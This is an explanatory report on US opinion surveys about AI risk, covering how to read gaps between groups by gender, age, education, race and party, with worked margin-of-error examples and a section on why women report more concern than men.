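# Differences in attitudes to AI risk by gender, age, education, race and party

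## What surveys of AI attitudes measure and how to read a gap between groups

People differ in how much they worry about artificial intelligence (AI) and in how firmly they want governments to control it. Some of these differences follow gender, age, education and income, race, and political party. The evidence comes mainly from opinion surveys, and the longest series come from the United States. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five national surveys, each worded differently, and found more negative than positive answers in every one. American opinion as a whole therefore leans towards worry, and groups differ mostly in how worried they are.

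A divide between two groups is usually measured by the gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of each group giving the same answer. If 48% of one group and 35% of another expect AI to harm society, the gap is 13 points. The size of the gap depends on what the pollster asked, which answers people could choose, who took part, and chance.

### What the questions ask about

The best-known measure is a question about emotion. Since 2021 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling and research organisation, has asked Americans whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results of this "concern question" by year. The "more concerned" share jumped sharply once, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 37% in November 2021 and 52% again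 in June 2026. The "more excited" share fell from 18% in November 2021 to 9% in June 2026. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, with a short definition of AI at the start, but this cannot explain the jump, which came after the wording changed.

The concern question measures whether people feel more concern or more excitement about AI, but not how strongly they feel either. Someone who is mildly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who lies awake worrying about AI. Someone who is equally thrilled and alarmed gives the middle answer.

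Other questions ask respondents for a forecast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey in which 5,119 adults said what effect they expected AI to have on society and on themselves over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one. For themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%, so many people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. These answers come closer to measuring risk perception, which is a person's judgement of how likely or how bad a harm is.

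A third approach is to ask people whether AI will do more harm or more good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of adults expected more harm than good from AI in daily life, while 34% expected more good than harm. On a separate question about one extreme danger, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People may also expect AI to be good in some areas and bad in others. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two survey waves by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, covers 13 areas. In it, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, and 69% expected it to be bad for privacy and data security.

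Questions about pace and regulation measure views on what is being done about AI, or what should be done, rather than feelings or forecasts. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. On regulation, 68% of Annenberg's respondents in the summer of 2026 said the government had done too little, and 67% of Pew's had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. These two results measure different things, because a person can want strict rules and doubt that Washington will write good ones. The "too little" answer also partly reflects opinions of the government in office at the time, which matters when comparing political parties.

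Two groups can differ on one of these questions and agree on the next, so a claim that young people or Democrats are "more worried about AI" needs to specify the worry. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, against 35% of those 65 and over, but between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was developing "too quickly". Democrats and Republicans differed on pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast, although similar shares of both wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

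### Middle answers and "not sure"

Survey results depend on the answer options as well as the question. Pew's concern question has a middle option, which 37% chose in June 2026. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side or give no opinion. That helps explain why concern outnumbers excitement by more than five to one in Pew's results, while "more harm" leads "more good" by only about three to two in Quinnipiac's. If mixed feelings are more common in one group than another, a middle option will draw more of that group away from both ends and change the gap between the groups.

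A middle answer may express ambivalence, a mix of favourable and unfavourable views. "Not sure" more often means having no view, and groups differ a good deal in how often they choose it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked respondents to forecast AI's effect on society, 21% of those 65 and over were not sure, compared with 8% of those under 30. Excluding these respondents raises the negative share from 48% to 52% in the younger group and from 35% to 44% in the older group, which shrinks the gap from 13 points to 8.

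Excluding people who are not sure can also widen a gap. On AI's effect on their own lives, 33% of women and 27% of men expected harm, a gap of 6 points, but 22% of women and 16% of men were not sure. Among people with a view, the shares are 42% and 32%, a gap of 10 points. The first calculation gives the share of a whole group that expects harm, and the second gives the share among members with a view. Both are legitimate, but a figure of one kind is not comparable with a figure of the other. Annenberg keeps the unsure in its percentages. Pew's concern question has no "not sure" option and only 1% skipped it in June 2026, so people without a view presumably chose one of the other answers, perhaps the middle one.

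### Who answers

Pollsters build a probability panel by drawing home addresses or telephone numbers at random and inviting the people they reach to take surveys regularly, usually online. They build an opt-in panel from volunteers, whom they find through advertisements, reward websites and sign-up pages. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg, Ipsos and AP-NORC use probability panels for the polls described here, and Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explains that the polls YouGov runs with *The Economist* are opt-in and describes one that went wrong.

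The choice between an opt-in sample and a probability panel matters most for comparisons by age and ethnicity. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three samples of each kind with reliable government figures on topics such as smoking, home ownership and receipt of benefits. The average error in the opt-in samples was 11.2 points for adults aged 18 to 29 and 2.6 points for those 65 and over. It was 10.8 points for Hispanic adults and 5.8 points for white adults. In the probability panels, the average error did not exceed 3.8 points for any group.

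Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click through surveys for the reward and misreport who they are. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) found that 12% of supposed under-30s in one opt-in sample claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. It also reports that 20% of under-30s in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its probability panel. An age gap in AI worry that appears only in opt-in polls therefore deserves little trust. It is less clear how far to trust party gaps in these polls, because the 2023 study did not break its errors down by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a far wider gap than the 7 points on Pew's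 concern question that summer. Both the wording and the sample differ, so the comparison cannot show which accounts for the wider gap.

Random recruitment does not guarantee a representative sample either. Of the panel members Pew invited in February 2026, 87% responded, but the response rate falls to 3% when it also counts people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pollsters partly correct for this by weighting. If adults under 30 make up 10% of the respondents and 20% of the population, each young respondent's answers count double. Pew weights on age, gender, education, race, party, past vote and other traits, including frequency of internet use, which is a sensible precaution for a survey about AI. Weighting cannot correct for a trait missing from the list, such as a distaste for technology that also makes people refuse online surveys.

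The gap between parties can also depend on how a survey classifies people who lean towards a party. In Pew's panel, 28% call themselves Republicans, 27% call themselves Democrats, and 45% choose "independent" or "something else". When asked a second time, most of that 45% say they lean towards one of the parties. Pew counts these leaners as partisans, which brings Republicans to 45% of adults and Democrats to 49%. If leaners hold milder views than declared partisans, a pollster who counts them as independents will report a wider party gap than Pew from the same answers.

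### The uncertainty of a gap

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error expresses how much. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that at the usual 95% level, about 95 of 100 identical surveys would land within the margin of the true value. The published figure covers the whole sample, and smaller groups have larger margins. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives the example of a survey of 1,000 adults that has a margin of 3 points overall but 6.9 points for its 200 Hispanic respondents. AAPOR adds that the margin of error applies only to probability samples. The "credibility interval" that opt-in pollsters publish looks the same but rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

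Weighting enlarges the margin of error because it makes the result depend more on some people's answers than on others'. Statisticians measure this increase with the design effect. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In an example from Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 have an effective sample size of 667.

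For a gap between two separate groups in one survey, the margin combines the uncertainty of both:

margin = 1.96 × √( D × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, D is the design effect, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For example, in Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, 47% of the 213 respondents under 30 expected AI's effect on the United States over ten years to be negative, compared with 30% of the 289 respondents aged 65 and over. The design effect was 1.67.

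1. For the young: 0.47 × 0.53 / 213 = 0.00117.
2. For the old: 0.30 × 0.70 / 289 = 0.00073.
3. The sum is 0.00190, and multiplying by 1.67 gives 0.00317.
4. The square root is 0.056, a standard error of 5.6 points.
5. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.110, or 11 points.

The gap is thus 17 points, give or take 11, so the true figure plausibly lies between 6 and 28. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it is modest or very large. Ignoring the design effect would reduce the margin to 8.5 points and overstate the precision. Even the 11 is approximate, because the design effect of 1.67 is for the full sample and can differ between groups. In Pew's February survey, for example, the margin was smaller for 505 Black respondents (4.9 points) than for 554 Asian respondents (5.6), despite the smaller sample.

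On the same Annenberg question, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans gave a negative answer. The same formula gives this 5-point gap a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is equally compatible with no party gap and with one of 10 points. Changes in a gap are even harder to establish. The age gap was 21 points in Annenberg's spring wave and seemed to narrow by 4 points in four months, but with the same design effect, the margin of error for that change is about 15 points. The true margin is somewhat smaller because most respondents took part in both waves, but it is unlikely to be small enough to establish a 4-point change. A series of surveys that all point the same way is much better evidence than any single pair.

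### From describing a gap to explaining it

A survey can show that a gap between groups is not due to chance without showing what caused it. Differences by age have three possible causes. An age effect comes from a stage of life: people near retirement, for example, have fewer working years for AI to disrupt. A period effect comes from events that touch everyone at once, such as the arrival of a new technology. A cohort effect belongs to a generation and stays with it as it grows older. One survey cannot separate age from cohort, because everyone who is 25 in 2026 was born at about the same time. Repeated surveys help but cannot fully separate the three effects, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. A shift in the same direction in every age group suggests a period effect. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports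 that excitement about AI has fallen in every age group since 2021. The members of a group such as "adults under 30" also change between surveys. Somebody who was 27 in 2021 had left the group by 2026, and somebody who was 15 had joined it.

A composition effect is a gap between two groups that arises because they differ in some other trait. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are worried, whatever their gender, and that 55% of women and 45% of men are Democrats, with the rest Republicans. Then 51% of women and 49% of men are worried, even though gender itself makes no difference. This 2-point gap is the 10-point difference in party membership multiplied by the 20-point difference in worry between the parties. A large gap can arise this way only if the groups differ sharply in the other trait and that trait is strongly related to worry.

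To test whether a gap reflects the groups' composition, researchers compare people who are alike in other traits, which is called controlling for those traits. Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian Americans' greater optimism about AI persists after controlling for gender, age, income and education. When controls shrink a gap, the original figure is still a correct description of the two groups, and the controls may have removed part of the explanation. If women worry more because of the jobs they hold, for example, controlling for occupation will shrink the gender gap by removing its cause.

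Five explanations recur across the divides. Groups may differ in their attitude to risk, especially in risk aversion, the preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. They may differ in risk exposure, which is how much their members could lose if the harm occurs, for example through their jobs. Familiarity may matter if people who use AI or know a lot about it judge it differently from people who have only heard of it. Social position may matter if people whom existing institutions have served well are more likely to trust those institutions to handle a new hazard. Supporters of a party may follow party cues, the signals its leaders send on an issue that most voters know little about.

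## How far apart the groups stood in 2026, and on which risks

### Overall concern

The groups are easiest to compare on a single survey question. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI. Overall, 38% were very concerned and 42% were somewhat concerned.

| Group | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 43% | 87% |
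| Men | 32% | 41% | 73% |
| Democrats | 49% | 40% | 89% |
| Independents | 42% | 38% | 80% |
| Republicans | 28% | 50% | 78% |
| Four-year degree | 39% | 47% | 86% |
| No four-year degree | 38% | 39% | 77% |
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 35% | 43% | 78% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 39% | 42% | 81% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 36% | 43% | 79% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 39% | 43% | 82% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 31% | 41% | 72% |

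Democrats and Republicans differ by 21 points on strong concern, women and men by 12, and graduates and non-graduates by 1. The generations are within 8 points of each other, or within 4 if the Silent Generation (people about 80 or older) is excluded. Quinnipiac's table has no breakdown by race.

Quinnipiac does not give the number of respondents in each group, so the margins of error here are rough estimates. If the sample had about as many men as women, the margin for the gender gap is about 6 points. If it had 400 supporters of each party, the margin for the party gap is about 8 points. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, but this poll alone is not quite enough to show that party divides people more than gender does.

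When the "somewhat concerned" are included, the gender gap grows slightly, to 14 points, and becomes the widest of the four. The party gap falls to 11 points, because half of all Republicans chose "somewhat". The education gap grows from almost nothing to 9 points, because graduates were more likely to be somewhat concerned and non-graduates were more likely to be unconcerned or to have no opinion. The generations still differ by only 4 points, excluding the small group over 80. Republicans and Democrats thus differ mainly in how strongly they worry, while men and women also differ in whether they worry at all. Among men, 25% were "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all", compared with 12% of women.

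Pew Research Center, like Quinnipiac, found small differences by age. On the concern question in June 2026, the "more concerned" share was between 47% and 59% in every age group, and it was higher among the youngest and oldest adults than among the middle-aged.

### Which harms divide ages and parties

Groups with similar levels of general concern can still differ widely over particular harms. The table covers the 13 areas in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer 2026 surveys. It shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect on each area over the next ten years, ordered from the widest age gap to the narrowest.

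| Area | Under 30 | 65 and over | Age gap | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment (summer) | 67% | 35% | 32 | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Household utility costs (spring) | 53% | 25% | 28 | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| Education and skills (summer) | 51% | 29% | 22 | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Creative arts (spring) | 53% | 32% | 21 | 49% | 40% | 9 |
| Accuracy of online news (summer) | 63% | 43% | 20 | 57% | 45% | 12 |
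| Jobs (summer) | 69% | 50% | 19 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The economy (spring) | 45% | 29% | 16 | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Medical research (spring) | 25% | 9% | 16 | 17% | 13% | 4 |
| Government services (spring) | 36% | 22% | 14 | 37% | 26% | 11 |
| Mental health (spring) | 53% | 41% | 12 | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| Competition with China (spring) | 45% | 36% | 9 | 47% | 40% | 7 |
| Children's safety online (summer) | 66% | 57% | 9 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
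| Privacy and data security (summer) | 72% | 64% | 8 | 74% | 65% | 9 |

Adults under 30 were more negative than those 65 and over, and Democrats more negative than Republicans, in all 13 areas. The average gap is 17 points by age and 11 by party. In most areas the margin of error is about 11 points for an age gap and 7 for a party gap, so several of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The consistent direction is stronger evidence, but the 13 results are not independent, because someone with a low opinion of AI in general will tend to rate it poorly in every area.

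The widest age gap, 32 points on the environment, is partly due to more older people being unsure (23% of those 65 and over, compared with 5% of those under 30). Excluding the unsure reduces the gap to about 25 points, which is still large. The next widest gap, on household utility costs, does not shrink when they are excluded. Both issues involve data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% of Gen Z and 59% of baby boomers opposed building one in their community, and opponents as a whole most often cited electricity costs and water use. For many young adults, AI's effect on the environment may be a local issue as well as a global one.

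Medical research was the only area where most people expected AI to do good. The share expecting a benefit was 57% in each party, but it was 43% among people under 30 and 63% among those 65 and over.

Every group was overwhelmingly negative about AI's effect on privacy, and only 5% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans expected an improvement. The age gap was narrow because large majorities of both the youngest and oldest adults expected harm, but the two groups differed in how bad they thought it would be. Among the youngest adults, 55% expected a "very negative" effect, compared with 36% of the oldest.

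The generations report similar concern to Quinnipiac, but the young are much gloomier in Annenberg's survey, which asked people to forecast AI's effects rather than say how concerned they were. On the environment, 47% of those 65 and over either expected good and bad effects to balance or were not sure, compared with 20% of those under 30. Older adults seem to be about as uneasy as younger ones but less definite about what will go wrong.

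Annenberg's report has no breakdown by gender, but Quinnipiac's does, on a shorter list of subjects. Women were more likely than men to expect AI to do more harm than good in health care (53% to 36%), in day-to-day life (61% to 49%) and in education (69% to 59%). They were also more likely to expect fewer job opportunities (74% to 65%). The gender gap was widest on health care, at 17 points, compared with a party gap of 10 points. The party gap was widest on jobs, where 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected fewer opportunities.

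The party gap on jobs also appears in a third survey. When CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs, 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expected a decrease. That 18-point gap is close to the 17 points in Quinnipiac's poll and the 16 in Annenberg's, although the surveys used different samples and wording.

The three surveys conflict on age. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Gen Z and 66% of baby boomers expected fewer jobs, and Annenberg found an age gap in the same direction. In the CBS News poll, the young were the least pessimistic: 57% of those under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 66% of those 65 and over. Differences in the samples are a more likely explanation than wording, because the CBS and Quinnipiac questions are very similar. YouGov ran the CBS poll and usually draws its samples from an opt-in panel. Quinnipiac and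 Annenberg used random samples, so their results deserve more weight on what young people think about jobs.

### Military uses

The widest gaps in Quinnipiac's March poll were over military use of AI. Overall, 51% of people opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Gen Z opposed it by 69% to 24% and millennials by 60% to 27%, while Gen X was nearly even. Baby boomers supported it by 49% to 40% and the Silent Generation by 47% to 32%, though a fifth of the Silent Generation gave no opinion. The parties were even further apart, with Democrats opposing it by 72% to 20% and Republicans supporting it by 56% to 27%.

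The country was almost evenly split on military surveillance "for security purposes", with 45% in favour and 44% against. Opposition was higher among Gen Z (58%) than baby boomers (36%), and among Democrats (60%) than Republicans (23%). Women's support was 13 points lower than men's for targeting and 12 points lower for surveillance. People with and without degrees supported each use at almost the same rate.

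These answers probably reflect more than attitudes to AI. Someone who distrusts the military, or the president who commands it, may oppose AI targeting without thinking AI especially dangerous. Quinnipiac didn't ask the same question about targeting without AI, so its poll can't separate that distrust from concern about AI.

Groups disagree about whether the military should use AI to pick targets, but few people in any group trust AI more than military leaders to make decisions about deadly force. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults from its opt-in panel in late March and early April which they trusted more, no more than 5% of any gender, age, education or party group chose the military's AI systems. A March Fox News poll found that 54% of voters who had served in the military were uncomfortable with autonomous weapons, and 90% wanted a human to make life-and-death decisions.

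### Extinction and loss of control

The share of people who fear that AI could destroy humanity depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. In YouGov's spring survey, 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. Groups should therefore be compared only within the same survey.

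YouGov's spring survey is the most useful because it breaks down answers on both extinction and everyday harms by gender, age, education and party. Its closest question to loss of control was about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", a milder prospect than an AI system that nobody can switch off. The table shows concern about extinction, the decline of human oversight and the replacement of human jobs. In each cell, the first figure is the share who were "very concerned" and the second is the share who were either "very" or "somewhat concerned".

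| Group | End of the human race | Decline of human oversight | Replacement of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16% / 45% | 58% / 82% | 42% / 73% |
| Women | 20% / 46% | 56% / 78% | 48% / 79% |
| Ages 18–29 | 15% / 43% | 54% / 79% | 41% / 70% |
| Ages 30–44 | 18% / 43% | 49% / 73% | 31% / 70% |
| Ages 45–64 | 19% / 48% | 63% / 87% | 49% / 80% |
| Ages 65 and over | 17% / 44% | 58% / 79% | 61% / 82% |
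| No degree | 20% / 46% | 57% / 78% | 48% / 76% |
| College degree | 14% / 43% | 57% / 84% | 40% / 76% |
| Democrats | 21% / 52% | 63% / 82% | 59% / 81% |
| Independents | 15% / 38% | 58% / 79% | 38% / 70% |
| Republicans | 18% / 48% | 48% / 78% | 42% / 79% |

In this survey, catastrophic risk divided people less than everyday harms did. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about job replacement, by 17 points, and about the concentration of power in technology companies, by 20 points. The difference on extinction was 3 points. The gap on human oversight was 15 points for strong concern, but only 4 when the "somewhat concerned" were included. The gap on jobs also shrank, from 17 points to 2, so the parties shared both worries but differed in how strongly they held them.

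Gender shows a similar contrast. Women were 10 or 11 points more likely than men to be very concerned about dependence on technology, less face-to-face contact and worse mental health. They were only 4 points more likely to be very concerned about extinction, and 2 points less likely to be very concerned about human oversight. Each respondent saw only 10 of the 15 everyday harms, so the margin of error for the gender gap on any one of those harms is at least 9 points. Still, women's extra concern seems to centre more on daily life and relationships than on control of the technology.

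Among people who gave a view, 59% of non-graduates were concerned about extinction, compared with 48% of graduates, a gap of about 11 points. The gap was only 3 points among all respondents because more non-graduates were not sure (22%, against 10% of graduates). The pattern was reversed for general concern about AI, with graduates more likely to be at least somewhat concerned.

The age figures are the least reliable. YouGov found that concern about extinction varied little with age, but this is weak evidence that age makes no difference, because YouGov also found older people much more worried about jobs than the young, the opposite of what the probability samples found. The race figures also need caution, because the Black and Hispanic samples had only about 150 people each. White adults were less likely to be very concerned about extinction (14%) than Black adults (25%) or Hispanic adults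 (27%), but the share who were at least somewhat concerned was between 43% and 47% in all three groups.

Two polls from 2025 also point to modest differences. In an April survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In August, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% of men and 17% of women chose AI, as did 21% of people under 30 and 11% of those 65 and over.

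In that August survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, which seems to contradict the other polls. But respondents could choose no more than three threats, and many Democrats may have used up their choices on dangers they ranked higher. Some 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and Democrats also chose a pandemic more often. The result therefore shows how people rank AI against other threats, not how much they fear it.

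The parties may no longer agree about extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, a gap of 17 points.

Part of the contrast with the spring survey comes from comparing ideologies instead of parties, since many Democrats call themselves moderate. This probably does not explain all of it, because in the CBS poll on jobs the gap between liberals and conservatives was only 4 points wider than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Either liberal opinion shifted during 2026 or chance differences between opt-in samples account for some of the change. If later polls repeat the result, left and right will be divided on extinction as well as on jobs and corporate power.

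### Large divides or a shared worry

One reading of these figures is that the groups differ enough to shape politics. This reading gives most weight to strong concern, assuming that people who feel strongly about an issue are the ones who vote, donate or protest over it. About half of Democrats are very concerned about AI, compared with little more than a quarter of Republicans, so candidates for the two parties' nominations face different levels of concern among their supporters. On military targeting, they would have to satisfy opposite majorities. The parties also differ on regulation. In March, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough.

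On the rival reading, the worry the groups share matters more than the gaps between them. At least 72% of every group in Quinnipiac's table were very or somewhat concerned. In 10 of Annenberg's 13 areas, people expecting harm outnumbered people expecting benefit in every age group and every party. Even among Republicans, 59% wanted more regulation. On this view, a politician of either party could campaign on the dangers of AI without offending most of their own side, and reports that focus on the gaps exaggerate how divided the public is.

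The readings differ on whether the strength or the direction of opinion matters more. On most harms the groups lean the same way but with different strength, which favours the shared-worry reading. The clearest exceptions are government uses of AI. Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides on military targeting and military surveillance. They also split, more mildly, on government services, where Republicans were slightly more likely to expect improvement than harm and Democrats were twice as likely to expect harm. A politician who wanted a partisan fight over AI would find one more easily on these issues than on privacy or children's safety.

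Both readings also assume that worry about AI affects how people vote, and there is little sign that it did in 2026. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Fox News found in March that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, well below the 86% for inflation and 81% for health care. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI either. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle it better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

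The gaps between the parties could change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. He notes that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The polls of 2026 may be an equally poor guide to how the parties would divide over AI after a wave of layoffs or a serious accident.

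## Why women report more concern than men

The gender gap in attitudes to AI predates chatbots. After controlling for other demographic traits, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that men saw significantly less risk than women in medical diagnosis by AI, driverless cars and AI generally. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) gives detailed figures from the February 2026 survey.

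| View | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society will be negative | 43% | 36% | 7 |
| AI's effect on society will be positive | 11% | 22% | 11 |
| AI's effect on them personally will be negative | 33% | 27% | 6 |
| AI's effect on them personally will be positive | 17% | 29% | 12 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 58% | 10 |
| AI is advancing at about the right pace | 14% | 23% | 9 |

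If half the respondents were women and the design effect was no more than 2, each gap has a margin of error of at most 4 points, so none of the gaps is likely to be due to chance.

Women were 11 or 12 points less likely than men to expect AI to do good, but only 6 or 7 points more likely to expect harm. These gaps differ in size partly because women more often answered "not sure." Among people with a view on AI's effect on society, women were 10 points more likely to expect harm and 12 points less likely to expect benefit. An explanation of the gender gap therefore has to account for women's lower optimism as well as their greater worry.

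Any explanation also has to fit the fact that the gender gap has narrowed in chatbot use but not in attitudes. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women told Pew that they had used a chatbot. By 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women said they used one. Pew changed the wording between the two surveys, but probably not enough to explain why the gap fell from 11 points to 3. In an earlier Pew survey, published in 2025, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The 2026 figures for AI's effect on society were almost identical, at 22% and 11%.

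Researchers have attributed the gap to women's dislike of risk, their jobs, their lesser familiarity with AI, their concern for other people and their anxiety about the technology. Some of the gap may reflect party, since more women than men are Democrats. Some may instead reflect the "white male effect", the finding that white men in the United States rate many hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races do.

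### Aversion to risk and exposure at work

In the conference paper *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues proposed that women see AI differently from men because they are, on average, less willing to take risks. Their finished study, *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence*, published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026, adds that women are also more exposed to AI's risks. They hold more of the clerical, administrative and service jobs that AI may disrupt, and fewer of the technical jobs in which it may create opportunities.

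In November 2023, YouGov surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from its opt-in panel. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. According to The Brighter Side News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, the average was 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men. Women's average was therefore 11% higher. Euronews (2026) reported this as women being 11% more likely to say that the risks outweigh the benefits, but the averages don't show how many people held that view. Both averages were slightly below the midpoint of 5, so neither women nor men leaned towards agreement on average.

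The researchers measured risk aversion by asking people to imagine choosing between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000, which is worth the same on average. At each level of education, more women than men chose the certain $1,000.

Among people who chose certain money over a gamble, women saw more risk in AI than men did, while men and women who took the gamble gave similar ratings. The gender gap therefore isn't only a result of more women than men being cautious. One possible reason for the gap among cautious people is that a single choice groups the mildly cautious with the extremely cautious, and the women in that group may be more cautious than the men. Another is that cautious women have more to lose from AI.

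A difference in how many women and men are risk-averse would probably be too small to explain the gap in concern about AI. Suppose women were 15 percentage points more likely than men to choose a certain payment over a gamble, and people who chose the payment rated AI's risks one point higher than those who gambled. The difference in risk aversion would then produce a gap of 0.15 points, less than a third of the 0.49 points that Borwein and colleagues found.

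The evidence on exposure has a similar weakness. The main measure of exposure was education, on the reasoning that more educated people can adapt more easily to technological change. People without a degree did see more risk in AI. But women are not less educated than men, and Hedrih (2026) notes in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* that they are rapidly overtaking men in post-secondary education. Education can therefore hardly explain why women worry more than men.

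The researchers also estimated each job's exposure, and women were more exposed on that measure. Even so, Fortune (2026) reports that women saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to complement their jobs or to automate them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the gap between women and men was wider on health care than on job opportunities, which also suggests that jobs are not the main reason for it.

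### What the job-odds experiment shows

The strongest part of the study is a preregistered experiment, for which the researchers recorded their predictions and methods in advance. Each participant read about a company considering generative AI and rated their support for adoption on a five-point scale. The researchers varied the stated chance that the AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. At 100%, men and women gave almost the same support. At 30%, support averaged 2.63 among women and 2.98 among men.

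In the experiment, worse odds reduced women's support more than men's. Because the researchers set the odds each person saw, prior differences between the people who saw good odds and those who saw bad ones cannot easily explain this result. It also counts against the idea that women dislike AI whatever it does, at least in the workplace.

It does not show why women respond more strongly, because nobody can randomly assign gender or risk aversion. A simple model makes the difficulty clearer. Let p be the chance of a net gain in jobs, G the value a person places on that gain, and L the weight they give to a net loss:

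support = p × G − (1 − p) × L

When p is 1, the loss has no effect. Men and women gave similar support in that case, so they seem to value the gain equally. When p is 0.3, the gender gap equals 0.7 times the difference between women's L and men's L. The observed gap was 0.35, so women gave the loss about half a point more weight on the five-point scale. Women may do so because they are risk-averse, because they think their own jobs would be among those lost, or because they care more about the people who would lose theirs, and each of these reasons would produce the same gap.

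In Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), Magistro says the pattern "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The study's design does not quite establish this, because lowering the odds of a good outcome also makes the expected outcome worse. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is greatest at 50% and slightly smaller at 30%, so dislike of uncertainty alone would make the gender gap widest near even odds. A heavier weight on losses would make the gap keep growing as the odds fall. According to the study's abstract, women's support falls more sharply than men's as the odds worsen.

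According to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*, women's support for government intervention also rose when job losses became more likely, while men's barely changed. Women's greater caution may therefore depend on what they expect from a particular use of AI, and politicians or companies could reduce it by credibly protecting workers. The experiment covered only AI at work, so it does not explain why women are also more worried about AI in schools or medicine.

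### Familiarity and confidence

A rival explanation is that women are more sceptical because they have had less chance to learn what AI can do for them. Magistro herself thinks this plays a part, pointing out that boys receive more encouragement in mathematics and science and that men dominate technology companies. Pew's 2026 figures are consistent with this explanation. More men than women had heard a lot about AI (55% against 41%) and were extremely or very confident in using chatbots (22% against 15%).

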